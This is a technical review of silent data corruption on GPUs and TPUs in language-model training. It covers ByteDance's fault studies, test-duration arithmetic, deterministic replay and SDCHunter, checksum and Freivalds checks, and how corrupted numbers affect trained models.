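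The faults appeared throughout the GPUs' first year. ByteDance found a quarter of them before deployment. Another quarter appeared in the first two months of service, another 10% by six months, and the remaining 40% around a year after deployment. These percentages come from only 23 GPUs, so the 40% is about nine GPUs.

The defective GPUs produced their first wrong results in nine different kinds of operation. Four GPUs first went wrong in matrix multiplication and three in attention, another core operation of language models. Another four first went wrong in an operation for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. The remaining kinds included simple steps such as averaging.

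The researchers then repeated the matrix multiplication on the first four GPUs in six number formats. One GPU failed only in 32-bit arithmetic and another only in 64-bit arithmetic, both of which run on the general-purpose CUDA cores. The other two failed in both formats and in two of the four formats tested on the Tensor Cores. All four GPUs gave correct results in BF16, the 16-bit format used for much of the computation in training. Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger.

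Lei and colleagues found a GPU that made errors when its matrix circuits multiplied BF16 numbers. The wrong values formed a regular pattern in the output, mostly in groups of four, and all came from one small block of the chip. The general-purpose circuits in the same block gave correct results for the same inputs.

Some faults also depended on the size of the numbers. Zheng and colleagues multiplied matrices with inputs from different ranges on three defective GPUs. In 32-bit arithmetic, two gave errors in every range, while the third failed only in certain ranges. The third GPU's errors were smaller than 0.001, so later calculations could easily mask them.

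None of the hardware monitors, including error-correction counts, temperatures and clock speeds, revealed the faults. The researchers also compared performance counters and the processor's own error reports with those of healthy GPUs and saw no difference. One GPU, however, always computed 64-bit matrix multiplication incorrectly and took 50 times as long as normal, so a simple speed test would have caught it.

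The two ByteDance teams disagree about whether memory can cause these errors. Zheng and colleagues rule it out because error-correcting codes (ECC) protect it. Lei and colleagues report a GPU on which a single bit of a stored number changed between being written and being read, and ECC reported no error. They traced the fault to the GPU's high-bandwidth memory and suspect that ECC failed. ECC should correct a single flipped bit, but it can't help if the bit flips on the way to memory, before the hardware computes the check bits. This case shows that engineers shouldn't exclude memory when they look for a fault.

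The GPUs also failed at very different rates. When Zheng and colleagues repeatedly replayed the work that had caused the original alarm, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, while the rarest fault appeared once in 100 million replays.

### How long a test has to run

If a defective GPU gives a wrong result with probability p on each repetition of a test, independently of the other repetitions, it passes n repetitions with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a tester needs about 3/p repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

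| Share of repetitions with an error | Repetitions needed | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 9.5 years |

Lei and colleagues describe a relatively easy case. They trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU that had already produced silent errors, and only one run gave a different result. If the true rate was one in 50, the 50 runs had a 64% chance of revealing the fault, and a tester would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance.

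Google's defective accelerators produced one wrong output per 1,100 hours, so the rule gives about 3,300 hours, or four and a half months, of continuous checking. An eight-hour test that triggered errors only as often as normal training does would find fewer than one in a hundred of them. Vendors' tests find far more, so they must trigger many faults much faster than normal training does.

After n repetitions of a test without an error, a tester can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 3/n, and only for that test under those conditions. If a GPU fails only on certain input values and the test never uses them, running the test longer won't reveal the defect. Engineers who suspect a defect therefore prefer to rerun the workload in which the problem appeared.

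Zheng and colleagues estimate how much computing it takes to find one defective GPU in a whole cluster by replaying training and watching for differences in the loss. If the fault visibly affects the loss in 1% of attempts, the search takes 2.9% of the computing of a full training run. At 0.01%, it takes 2.9 times the computing of the full run.

### Making training repeatable

After each step of a large training job, the accelerators add up their gradients, the proposed corrections to the model's parameters, and every accelerator receives the sum. An error in one accelerator therefore reaches all of them at once, and the sum doesn't show which one caused it. Comparing two runs of the same training doesn't reliably identify the source either, because even healthy GPUs don't normally produce identical results.

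The main reason is rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0, while doing the subtraction first leaves 1. The order of additions therefore affects the result, and on a GPU that order can depend on which of thousands of parallel calculations finishes first. The order can also change when a network link fails and the communication software chooses a different route.

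To remove these differences, ByteDance fixes the random number seeds, the order in which GPUs add numbers and the way they communicate. Two runs from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, then match bit for bit if the hardware and software are sound. This is called deterministic replay. Zheng and colleagues report that the restrictions change the time per training step by less than 0.01%. ByteDance therefore keeps them on during normal training, so a replay repeats exactly what the GPUs did when the error occurred. The restrictions also cut overall debugging time by 70%.

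ByteDance can't save money by replaying a training job on only a few GPUs to find a defective one, because the training software divides the work differently depending on how many GPUs it uses. In one experiment, going from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did.

### How SDCHunter finds the defective GPU

ByteDance had a replay method before SDCHunter, the system Zheng and colleagues developed. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method divides the machines into groups in two ways. With 24 machines numbered from 0, for example, the first division makes six groups of four neighbours, and the second puts every sixth machine together. If the error appears in the group with machines 12 to 15 and then in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19, machine 13 is defective. The method needs only two rounds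 of replay, but the error must appear in both, so a fault that shows up in half of all replays is found only a quarter of the time.

SDCHunter instead compares groups of GPUs that do the same work. In large training jobs, each group holds a complete copy of the model, divided among its GPUs, and normally processes its own share of the data. SDCHunter uses these copies as follows:

1. When the loss jumps or the program crashes without a clear cause, the system reloads the latest checkpoint.
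2. It divides the groups into two halves and gives both halves the same data. Each group now has a counterpart in the other half that should produce exactly the same numbers.
3. It replays fewer than 100 training steps and computes hashes of the data that pass from one stage of the model to the next. A hash is a short fingerprint that almost always changes if the data change. Different hashes reveal a faulty group. If it is unclear which of two groups is wrong, a third copy on spare machines decides.
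4. Engineers remove the faulty group and restart training from a verified checkpoint, within an hour.
5. Away from the main job, SDCHunter replays the faulty step on the suspect group and a healthy one, and hashes the result of every layer. The first difference leads to the operation that went wrong and the GPU that ran it.
6. Engineers confirm the defect by replaying the same work many times on that GPU and by running the vendor's tests. This also takes less than an hour.

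The search has two phases because detailed checks are slow. Hashing data only where GPUs communicate slows training by 4.3%, while hashing the output of every operation makes it almost eight times as slow. Heavy monitoring can also hide the fault. On two defective GPUs the error rate fell when the researchers recorded more, probably because the recording changed the timing inside the chip.

The method assumes that at least one copy of the calculation is right, so it can't find a design error that all the GPUs share. Hashes can also differ when the hardware isn't defective. Lei and colleagues traced one mismatch in their system to a bug in the training software, which had written data to the wrong place in memory.

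The short replay also limits which faults SDCHunter can find reliably. By the 3/p rule, 100 steps give a 95% chance of reproducing a fault only if it appears in at least about 3% of steps. The rarest faults in the study appeared once in 100 million replays, which is hard to reconcile with a 100-step replay. Those rates may refer to replays of much smaller pieces of work, many of which make up one training step. Even so, finding the rarest faults in 100 steps would require luck.

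### What the 100% figure means

Zheng and colleagues compared SDCHunter with other methods on 40 GPUs, and also on faults that they created artificially by changing numbers during training.

| Method | Share of the 40 GPUs found | Share of artificial faults found |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's diagnostic tools | 30% | – |
| GPU-Burn, a public stress test | 20% | – |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% | – |
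| Watching the loss and the size of the gradients | 25% | 16–17% |
| Checking that optimiser values stay within calculated limits | 50% | 33% |
| Hardware Sentinel, Meta's analysis of crashes and exceptions | 17.5% | – |
| Recording and comparing all data | 100% | 100% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% |

SDCHunter had itself identified the 40 GPUs in ByteDance's clusters, so its score on them had to be 100% and doesn't show what share of all defective GPUs it finds. SDCHunter also starts only after something looks wrong, and 15 of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues detected caused no visible failure. If those incidents are typical, most defects would not prompt a search until they caused more obvious damage.

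The artificial faults are a fairer test because the researchers knew about every one. SDCHunter found 91% of them, on average three steps after they occurred. However, changing a number in a program only approximates what a defective circuit does.

The comparison is more useful for judging the other methods. NVIDIA's tools found only 12 of the 40 defective GPUs, so a GPU that passes them may still be defective. Recording and comparing all data would find every fault, but it slowed training well over a thousandfold in ByteDance's measurements, which is too slow to use.

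Other ByteDance teams give different figures for NVIDIA's diagnostics. Wan and colleagues report that the diagnostics find 70% of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues report two out of eight (25%). Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that their eight GPUs had already passed strict stress tests before entering the training cluster, so the sample lacked the faults that are easy to detect. The 30% reported by Zheng and colleagues probably has the same explanation, because ByteDance screens its GPUs before deployment. The figures of 25% and 30% are therefore the relevant ones for a cluster in service.

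### Replay at other companies

Google and Meta also use deterministic replay. Google originally needed many hours to find a TPU with silent errors and then had to repeat many possibly corrupt training steps. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google now immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each chip to find where the corruption started. Zheng and colleagues note that Google has not published the details. Its reports on the Gemini models also don't include the number of defective TPUs or which parts failed, so far more is public about defective GPUs than about defective TPUs.

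Meta has described two methods. In the first, engineers train briefly on smaller and smaller parts of the cluster until they isolate the server that produces "not a number" results. This fails if the error doesn't return during the search. In the second, each server trains a known model on fixed data, and engineers look for servers whose results differ. Salpekar and colleagues describe a version that compares the checkpoints from many runs after a fixed number of steps. The second method is easy to run on any suspect server, but Meta warns that it can verify calculations only for the values it uses. It can therefore miss faults that depend on the input, like those at ByteDance.

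*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026), a newer proposal from an independent researcher, describes an open-source system that replays selected parts of the training work on the same GPUs while the main job runs, rather than waiting for an alarm. Several GPUs that hold the same part of the model perform the same calculation, and the system flags any GPU whose result differs from that of a clear majority, so it needs no separate reference machine. In the published training jobs that Wang lists, between six and 192 GPUs held each part of the model, which is enough for a vote. The system also marks a checkpoint as trustworthy only after replays have found no errors, so that engineers don't restart training from corrupted data.

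### Do GPUs wear out, or were they weak from the start?

Zheng and colleagues blame ageing for the faults they found. They cite how late the faults appeared, the rising error rates and a vendor analysis suggesting that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects. Some of Google's defective chips gave errors from the start, while in others the defect got worse in service. Mitra and colleagues call the second group early-life failures and don't expect ordinary ageing to explain them.

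In both accounts, some chips get worse in use. The accounts differ on whether this mainly happens to chips that left the factory with a hidden flaw or could happen to any chip used heavily enough. The vendor's finding doesn't settle this, because the resistance of a connection made too thin at the factory would also change under heavy use.

The date a fault appears also doesn't show whether the chip was defective from the start or damaged later. At Google's median error rate for accelerators, a defect present from the first day would have a 50% chance of producing no wrong output in the first month of continuous work, and several more months could pass before anyone noticed an error. Failing a test that the chip once passed is better evidence of damage, but it isn't conclusive. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU that failed a diagnostic test, passed every test after a restart, and failed again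 a month later.

Comparing failure rates by age would be the best way to tell whether weak chips or ageing is the main problem. Weak chips fail early, so the monthly failure rate among GPUs still in service should fall if they are the main problem and rise if ageing is. ByteDance's 23 cases show some evidence of both, with about three new faults a month in the first two months of service, fewer than one a month over the next four, and then a cluster around a year. But Zheng and colleagues do not report how many GPUs had reached each age, and a new test or a new kind of training work could also cause a sudden rise in detections.

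The other ByteDance study suggests the opposite. Lei and colleagues detected 13 incidents in the first half of their 35 million GPU-hours and only five in the second, and they attribute the drop to removing faulty GPUs. We would expect such a drop if a limited number of GPUs were weak. With so few incidents, though, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten if the underlying rate had not changed.

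Measurements on healthy GPUs could provide stronger evidence of whether ageing or hidden defects cause the errors. Ageing affects every transistor, so GPUs with similar workloads should all gradually need a higher voltage to run at the same speed, including those that have never made an error. An operator could measure the lowest voltage each GPU needs to run at a fixed speed when it enters service and every few months afterwards. If only a few GPUs came to need a higher voltage while the rest stayed stable, hidden defects would be the better explanation.

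If most GPU failures come from weak chips, longer stress tests before deployment would prevent many of them, and GPUs that survive their first months would be more trustworthy. If GPUs fail because they wear out, operators need to test older ones more often.

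## Checking the results of a computation while it runs

No screening programme finds every defective chip, so an operator can instead check whether each result is right as the chip produces it. The check runs on the real inputs and in the real execution context, so nobody has to guess which test program would trigger a fault. It can also catch transient upsets, which leave no damage for a later test to find. The main obstacle is the extra computation, because the obvious way to check a calculation is to do it again.

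### Repeating the calculation

If an operator runs a calculation twice and the results differ, at least one is wrong, and a third run can settle which by majority vote. Tung and colleagues estimated that duplication doubles the computing resources needed and voting triples them. Because errors are rare, an operator can avoid most third runs by starting one only when the first two results differ.

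Running a computation twice on the same chip and comparing the results catches transient upsets. Like ITHICA, this also catches many defects, and Mitra and colleagues don't regard identical repeated errors as a major concern in complex chips. But one of ByteDance's GPUs got 64-bit matrix multiplication wrong every time, and if both runs gave the same wrong answer, the comparison would miss the error. Doing the second run on another chip removes this risk, provided the software is deterministic.

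Designers can also build the repetition into the chip. Mitra and colleagues estimate that duplicating a block of logic adds more than 100% to the block's area and energy. An alternative is parity prediction, in which a separate circuit works out from the inputs whether the output should contain an odd or an even number of 1s. This can add almost as much overhead as duplication. If the block's outputs share circuitry, the overhead is lower but can still exceed 20%. One defect may then flip two output bits at once, which leaves the parity unchanged.

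In lockstep, the strictest form of repetition, two cores execute the same instructions side by side while a circuit continually compares their outputs. Chip makers build such pairs into the small processors that control brakes and steering in cars, but cloud servers lack the necessary circuits. *Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing cloud programs cycle by cycle slows them 50-fold and needs special hardware. Keeping a complete replica on another server more than doubles the processor time and memory used.

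To save memory, large training jobs already discard many intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises SpareTrain, a system that uses this repeated work and idle GPU time to reduce the overhead of full duplication.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* proposes duplicating only a sample of the work. One extra group of accelerators holds a copy of the model. At each step, it repeats the work of one other group and compares the gradients. In a job with 100 groups, this takes about 1% more accelerators and checks 1% of the work. The researchers compare the idea to the scanners that Google ran on standby machines while it trained Gemini.

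### Checksums for matrix products

Matrix multiplication allows a check that takes much less computation, because a program can calculate certain sums of the result's entries from the inputs without calculating the result itself. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published this method, called algorithm-based fault tolerance, in 1984.

Suppose that matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To predict the column sums of C, add up each column of A, which gives (4, 6), and multiply by B:

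- 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62
- 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

To predict the row sums of C, add up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiply A by these two numbers:

- 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
- 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

The predictions hold because adding first and then multiplying gives the same result as multiplying first and then adding. Suppose a faulty circuit turns the 50 into 51.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual row sum | Predicted row sum |
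|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | **51** | **94** | **93** |
| Actual column sum | 62 | **73** | | |
| Predicted column sum | 62 | **72** | | |

Only row 2 and column 2 have mismatched sums, so the error is in the entry where they cross. Both sums are too large by 1, so subtracting 1 from the entry corrects it.

To multiply two n × n matrices in the ordinary way, a chip needs about n multiplications and n additions for each of the n² entries, or about 2n³ operations in total. The column check needs n² additions to sum the columns of A, 2n² operations to multiply the sums by B, and n² additions to sum the columns of C. The row check needs the same number, so the two checks together take 8n² operations, or 4/n as many as the multiplication itself. At n = 4,096, that is about 0.1%.

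Checking takes much longer on real GPUs than this figure implies. In *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026) measured a more elaborate check of this family on an NVIDIA H100. The smallest product took 0.35 milliseconds to compute and 0.78 to check, and the largest took 12.5 to compute and 3.1 to check. The GPU's matrix circuits compute the product very quickly, while the check spends its time reading memory and starting many small tasks. Even a plain checksum took 0.46 milliseconds on the smallest product, although other work was sharing the GPU at the time.

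Building the checksum into the multiplication program adds less overhead. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) reports an average of 12% on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. An earlier program for NVIDIA GPUs added 9%, but it multiplied 32-bit numbers, which takes roughly ten times as long as the 16-bit multiplication used for AI, so the same checking would add a much larger percentage to a 16-bit multiplication.

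Checksums locate a single error well but multiple errors poorly. Two errors in different rows and columns cause mismatches in two row sums and two column sums, which leaves four possible positions. When Napolean and colleagues put two errors into each product, the checksum detected every faulty product but located only two of the 80 errors. Errors can also cancel out. Four errors at the corners of a rectangle, two of +1 and two of −1, can leave every row and column sum unchanged. A defect can cause several errors at once, as in ByteDance's GPU, which produced wrong values in groups of four. An operator who only needs a correct result can recompute the product whenever any sum doesn't match.

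### Freivalds' random check

The row check above uses a column of 1s, so it always misses errors that cancel out within each row. In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed using a random column r of 0s and 1s instead. The checker multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that product with C times r. This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a column, or about 6n² operations.

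In the example with the wrong entry 51, r = (0, 1) reveals the error because the first route gives (22, 50) and the second gives (22, 51). With r = (1, 0), both routes give (19, 43), and the error goes undetected. The appendix of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains why a wrong product goes undetected at most half the time, whatever the errors are. If all the random choices are fixed except the one that multiplies a particular wrong entry of C, at most one of its two possible values, 0 and 1, can hide the error in that row. Each new random column halves this limit, so after 20 rounds the chance of missing a wrong product is less than one in a million.

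Drawing the random numbers from a wider range makes the check more likely to catch an error. For exact arithmetic, *Maverick* (2026), a paper on verifying the output of language models, puts the chance of missing an error at no more than one divided by the number of values that each random number can take. The paper also notes that when the original calculation is a matrix times a single column, the check takes as much computation as repeating it. Generating text for one user, one word fragment at a time, consists largely of such products, whereas a server that processes many users together has full matrices to check.

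*Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the overhead of ten rounds of the check on three kinds of hardware. The overhead fell in proportion to 1/n as the matrix size n grew. It was higher in BF16 because the check's narrow matrices make poor use of the fast circuits that compute the main product.

### Small errors hide in the rounding

All these checks calculate the same number in two ways and compare the results. On a real accelerator, the two calculations round differently, so even sound hardware gives small disagreements and the checker needs a tolerance. If the tolerance is too tight, healthy chips will raise alarms, and if it is too loose, the check will miss real errors.

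The classical formula for the tolerance is valid only if the number of terms in each sum, multiplied by the relative rounding error of the format, is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, this product is 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic and 32 in BF16, so the formula gives no usable tolerance in BF16. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* reports that using the formula in BF16 caused false alarms on healthy machines.

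They then tested the checksum in 32-bit arithmetic on 15 machines with known silent errors, and it regularly flagged errors on only one. The researchers suggest that many errors were too small to detect, that some arose outside matrix multiplication, and that the extra work of checking changed the load and made the faults rarer. The number format may also have mattered, since some of ByteDance's defective GPUs failed only in certain formats.

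Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the normal disagreements instead of deriving a limit from theory. Khosla used 20,000 products on one NVIDIA T4 GPU, with about 80 million row sums, to set a tolerance that should cause one false alarm per million products. Khosla then flipped bits in finished BF16 results. A BF16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets its scale, and seven for its digits. The check caught 76% of single flips in the exponent, short of the 90% goal Khosla had set beforehand. It caught none of the 600 cases with flips in the three lowest digit bits, which change a number by roughly 0.4% to 3%. The tolerance applies only to that GPU model and setup, and relies on extrapolating far beyond the measured disagreements.

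Accelerators usually add up BF16 products in 32-bit arithmetic and round to 16 bits only when they store the result. Gao and colleagues check the sums before this rounding, which lets them detect errors about 1,000 times smaller than they could afterwards. Their method caught every flip in the top five exponent bits and raised no false alarms, but it requires a modified multiplication program. Napolean and colleagues leave NVIDIA's program unchanged, have it output the 32-bit result, and round that result after the check. The extra memory traffic makes the multiplication take 3% to 58% longer, depending on the shape of the matrices.

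Experiments that flip bits in finished results also overstate how well checks work. A defect can cause a smaller error if it strikes while the chip is still adding up a sum and the running total is small. When Napolean and colleagues altered running totals inside the GPU, some errors were only 2% to 9% of the size of a typical entry. The check still detected the faulty products, but settings that had located every error in finished results located only 55% of these errors. After the researchers tuned the system for smaller errors, it located nearly all of them. When they flipped a single bit at a random position, it located and repaired 42% of the errors, and many of the others were too small to distinguish from rounding.

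### Faults outside the reach of a check

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites a figure of 43% to 97% for the share of language models' running time spent on matrix multiplication. The rest includes steps such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions using exponentials. The checksum can't check softmax because the sum of the exponentials is not the exponential of the sum. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a version of Freivalds' check that works on the ordinary matrix products after this step, using random weights from a bell curve and a tolerance for rounding. Softmax still needs another check, such as repeating the computation.

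Checksums that cover only matrix multiplication would probably miss many faults. Fewer than a third of ByteDance's defective GPUs first went wrong in matrix multiplication or in attention, which combines matrix products with softmax. A checksum also doesn't detect errors in its inputs, so if an earlier fault corrupted matrix A, the check will still pass as long as the multiplication is correct.

Duplication can miss a design flaw that all the chips share, because it compares them with one another and not with the specification. The flawed Pentiums would all have produced the same wrong quotient, and a majority vote would have accepted it. Boeing reduced this risk in the 777 by building each of its main flight computers with three different makes of processor. An AI developer could similarly repeat a calculation on a GPU and a TPU, but the two round differently, so the comparison would again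 need a tolerance.

Checksums have an advantage in detecting design errors because they add up numbers before multiplying, so the multipliers receive different inputs in the check than in the product. A design error that affects only certain inputs would therefore probably make the two results disagree, although a small difference could still fall within the tolerance.

The checker may also be faulty. If it runs on the chip that made the error, a permanent defect can corrupt the result and the check in the same way, and Napolean and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee. A defect that affects only the checker is less dangerous, since it usually causes false alarms. Software mistakes can also hide errors. Khosla's first analysis program missed errors so large that the disagreement was no longer a finite number, because comparing it with the tolerance returned false. In some tests,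 this lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points.

### Checking only part of the work

TrainSDC, a method from Xia and colleagues, saves time by repeating only the calculation of the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words a model attends to. Their experiments showed that errors in these numbers are hard to notice later but have lasting effects. TrainSDC compares short fingerprints of the two results. For most other steps, it looks for sudden changes in the size of the numbers, comparing each GPU with the others. These checks slowed training of two small models by 1.7% to 6.8%. The method assumes that faults are transient, so a GPU that always makes the same mistake would pass the repeated calculation.

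Other methods monitor training for signs of error. The optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, keeps running averages of recent gradients. In 2023, Yi He, Mike Hutton and colleagues proposed setting limits on such values and returning to an earlier state whenever one went outside them. Altenbernd and colleagues object that gradients in language-model training can legitimately reach extreme values, so the limits are hard to justify, and that harmless errors also trigger a return. In ByteDance's comparison, a check of this kind missed half of the defective GPUs.

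Altenbernd and colleagues instead look for abrupt changes in the size of the parameter updates and the gradients, and repeat the latest step when they see one. This takes about 1% of the running time or less. They tested it on one GPU, with artificial errors and models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. By design, the method ignores errors that don't visibly disturb an update.

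#### Sampling

Sampled checking runs a thorough check for a small part of the running time. Mitra and colleagues argue that this suits manufacturing defects, which are permanent and keep causing errors, so a check that misses one error can catch a later one. But a chip may corrupt many results before that happens. If checks cover 1% of the running time, they miss 99 errors on average before the first detection.

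At the median error rate of Google's defective accelerators, checks that cover 1% of a chip's running time would take about 110,000 hours, or more than 12 years, to catch one error on one of these chips. A job with ten such chips would detect its first error after about 15 months. Sampling at this level can measure how often errors occur across a large fleet and find the worst chips, but it can't protect a particular result.

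Orthrus, a system for cloud programs on CPUs, such as databases, reduces the computation that must be repeated by checking two parts of a program differently. The control part receives requests and passes data along without changing it, so a checksum calculated when the data arrives and verified later reveals corruption. The data part changes the data, so Orthrus repeats its operations on another core and compares the results. In Memcached, a widely used data store, the control part has more than 20 times as much code as the data part, so this approach avoids most of the repetition.

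When cores are scarce, Orthrus repeats only some operations. It prioritizes operations it has not checked recently and types of instruction that often go wrong on defective CPUs. Liu and colleagues tested it on four programs with artificial errors. It detected 87% of the corruptions with one core set aside for checking, 91% with two and 96% with four. The programs ran about 4% slower, not counting the extra cores. Orthrus misses an error that makes the control part call the wrong operation, such as reading a record instead of inserting one, because it repeats the same wrong operation.

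### Checks in production

Cloud companies use several of these methods, mostly on selected work. Gao and colleagues report that production software for Ascend accelerators includes their checksum, and ByteDance runs its own checks during training. According to *Silent Data Corruption*, a Google page for cloud customers, many Google systems repeat some computations and compare the results, and protect data with checksums from start to end of a process.

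Google advises customers to check critical operations every time, or to check a sample if that takes too much computation. For encryption, it suggests encrypting on one CPU and decrypting on another. That test would have exposed the core that made errors in AES encryption that only the same core could reverse.

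## What an undetected error does to a model

The harm done by errors that get past every test and check depends partly on what the wrong numbers look like. In most experiments, researchers have had to guess. They typically flip one randomly chosen bit in a correct number from a running model and let the program continue.

### What the wrong numbers look like

Tung and colleagues simulated stuck-at faults in the circuits of an NVIDIA GPU, which took more than three million simulator hours. They ran 63 small programs that mostly add and multiply numbers or matrices, and compared some 600 million wrong values in the programs' output with the right ones.

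Of the wrong values, 50.7% were zeros and 48.3% were other ordinary numbers. Only 1% were infinities or NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an impossible calculation such as zero divided by zero. A number becomes infinite or NaN only if every bit of its exponent is 1, and a fault rarely sets them all to 1.

Most of the zeros came from faults in the control logic, which can stop an operation from running and leave the output memory with the zeros it held at the start. In a real program, that memory may hold an old result instead, so the share of zeros partly reflects the experiment's setup.

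Training software often watches for NaN and infinity because they are easy to spot. The NVIDIA team concludes that this check may catch only a small part of silent corruption. However, the 1% is a share of wrong values, and the check probably catches a larger share of faults. A fault that corrupts ten thousand values needs to produce only one NaN to raise an alarm, since almost any calculation that uses a NaN also returns NaN.

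The errors also differed from random single-bit flips. Among the wrong values that were ordinary numbers, fewer than 40% differed from the right value in just one bit, whereas Alibaba had reported 72% to 98% for its CPUs. Faults changed the exponent less often than the digits. Wrong values also tended to appear at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth position, because a GPU runs threads in groups that share circuits. The groups of four wrong values on one of ByteDance's defective GPUs were similarly regular.

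The size of the error depends heavily on which bit flips. In the BF16 number 0.5, flipping the lowest mantissa bit gives 0.504, while flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10^38. Half of the 16 bits belong to the exponent, so an experiment that picks bits at random produces enormous errors more often than the simulated faults did. Such an experiment also leaves out faults that corrupt many values at once.

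The NVIDIA simulation has limitations. Commercial simulators generally don't support the more realistic fault models from factory testing, which include short circuits between wires, small delays and defects inside standard cells. Tung and colleagues argue that this matters little because errors from most local defects travel to the output along the same paths, though they accept that some kinds of defect may spread errors more widely. They did not test this argument, and in the factory studies stuck-at faults reproduced the behaviour of very few real defects. Stuck-at faults are also always active, unlike many real defects. The simulated GPU had two multiprocessors, compared with 132 in an H100.

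### Training with one faulty GPU

*LLM-PRISM*, another study from NVIDIA and the University of Rochester, tested how such errors affect training. The researchers simulated faults in the H100's RTL and collected more than 6,000 error patterns that the chip's own detectors had missed. They then trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Each run used 16 H100s, and software corrupted the numbers on one of the chips to match the patterns. The researchers completed 7,664 runs, varying when the errors began, how often they occurred and which calculations they affected.

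The faulty runs went wrong in four ways:

- **Spike and recover:** the loss occasionally becomes NaN, the software skips that step, and training returns to its normal course.
- **Spike and degrade:** NaNs appear so often that the software skips many steps, and the loss rises.
- **Silent degradation:** no NaN appears, but the loss settles at a worse level.
- **Gradual drift:** the loss looks normal, while the model's parameters move steadily away from those of a fault-free run.

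According to the paper, an experiment that injects a single error can show only the first pattern, so it makes training look more robust than it is.

The researchers judged each finished model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A fault-free run produced a model with a perplexity of 28.54, meaning it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between 28 or 29 equally likely words. Fault-free runs differ by up to 1%, so the researchers counted any result within 1% of 28.54 as unchanged. Between 57% and 76% of the faulty runs were unchanged, depending on the model and the number format. These shares also depend on the error rates the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often a real defect would do harm.

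Errors in up to one step in 100 had no measurable effect on perplexity, which began to worsen at about one step in 20. Even when errors hit every step in FP16, a 16-bit format with fewer exponent bits than BF16, the median perplexity was 28.58, but one run in 20 ended at about 192 or worse.

The number format strongly affected how the smaller model failed.

| Format | Unchanged | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
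|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8, an 8-bit format, can represent only a narrow range of numbers, so an error either stays small or overflows and ruins the run. FP16 allows errors that are large but finite, and some FP16 runs finished with a perplexity about 600% above normal. FP8 runs crashed most often, but the paper ranks FP8 as the most resilient format because almost all the runs that finished were sound. This ranking makes sense for a developer who has to trust the finished model, since a crash wastes computing time but doesn't produce a damaged model that appears sound.

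Errors also did more harm in some calculations than in others. Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. Errors in the parameter gradients were mostly harmless, because the software averages these gradients over all 16 GPUs and the optimizer smooths them over time. Errors in the forward pass, or in the gradients passed from layer to layer, spread through the calculation before any averaging, and at comparable error rates they crashed about 60% of runs.

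A developer who watched only the loss would have missed some of the damage. The researchers gave the larger models two language tests, one on filling in missing words in children's stories and one on working out what a pronoun refers to. Models from the spike-and-recover and gradual-drift runs scored lower than fault-free models on both, even though their perplexity was nearly normal.

### Training on real defective machines

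*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, by researchers at Harvard and Amazon, studied real hardware defects. A cloud provider lent the team 15 machines that had failed its tests. Each ran the same deterministic training as a healthy machine, so any difference in their results came from a hardware error.

On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from the attention calculations were wrong, while three machines made no errors in that experiment. Some wrong values were trillions of times too large, but the combined effect of the errors on each step was small. The error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of their true size, and it stayed below 2% on 12 of the 15 machines.

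The researchers then trained a model with about 8 billion parameters for 2,500 steps. The loss curves matched those of the healthy machine almost exactly, but the parameters drifted apart. They drifted at similar speeds on machines with very different error rates. One machine made no error for 450 steps and then drifted quickly. The researchers conclude that the errors only push training onto a different path, and that the parameters then drift apart because training is sensitive to small changes. The distance between two sets of parameters is therefore a poor measure of harm, since a healthy run given its data in another order also ends with different parameters.

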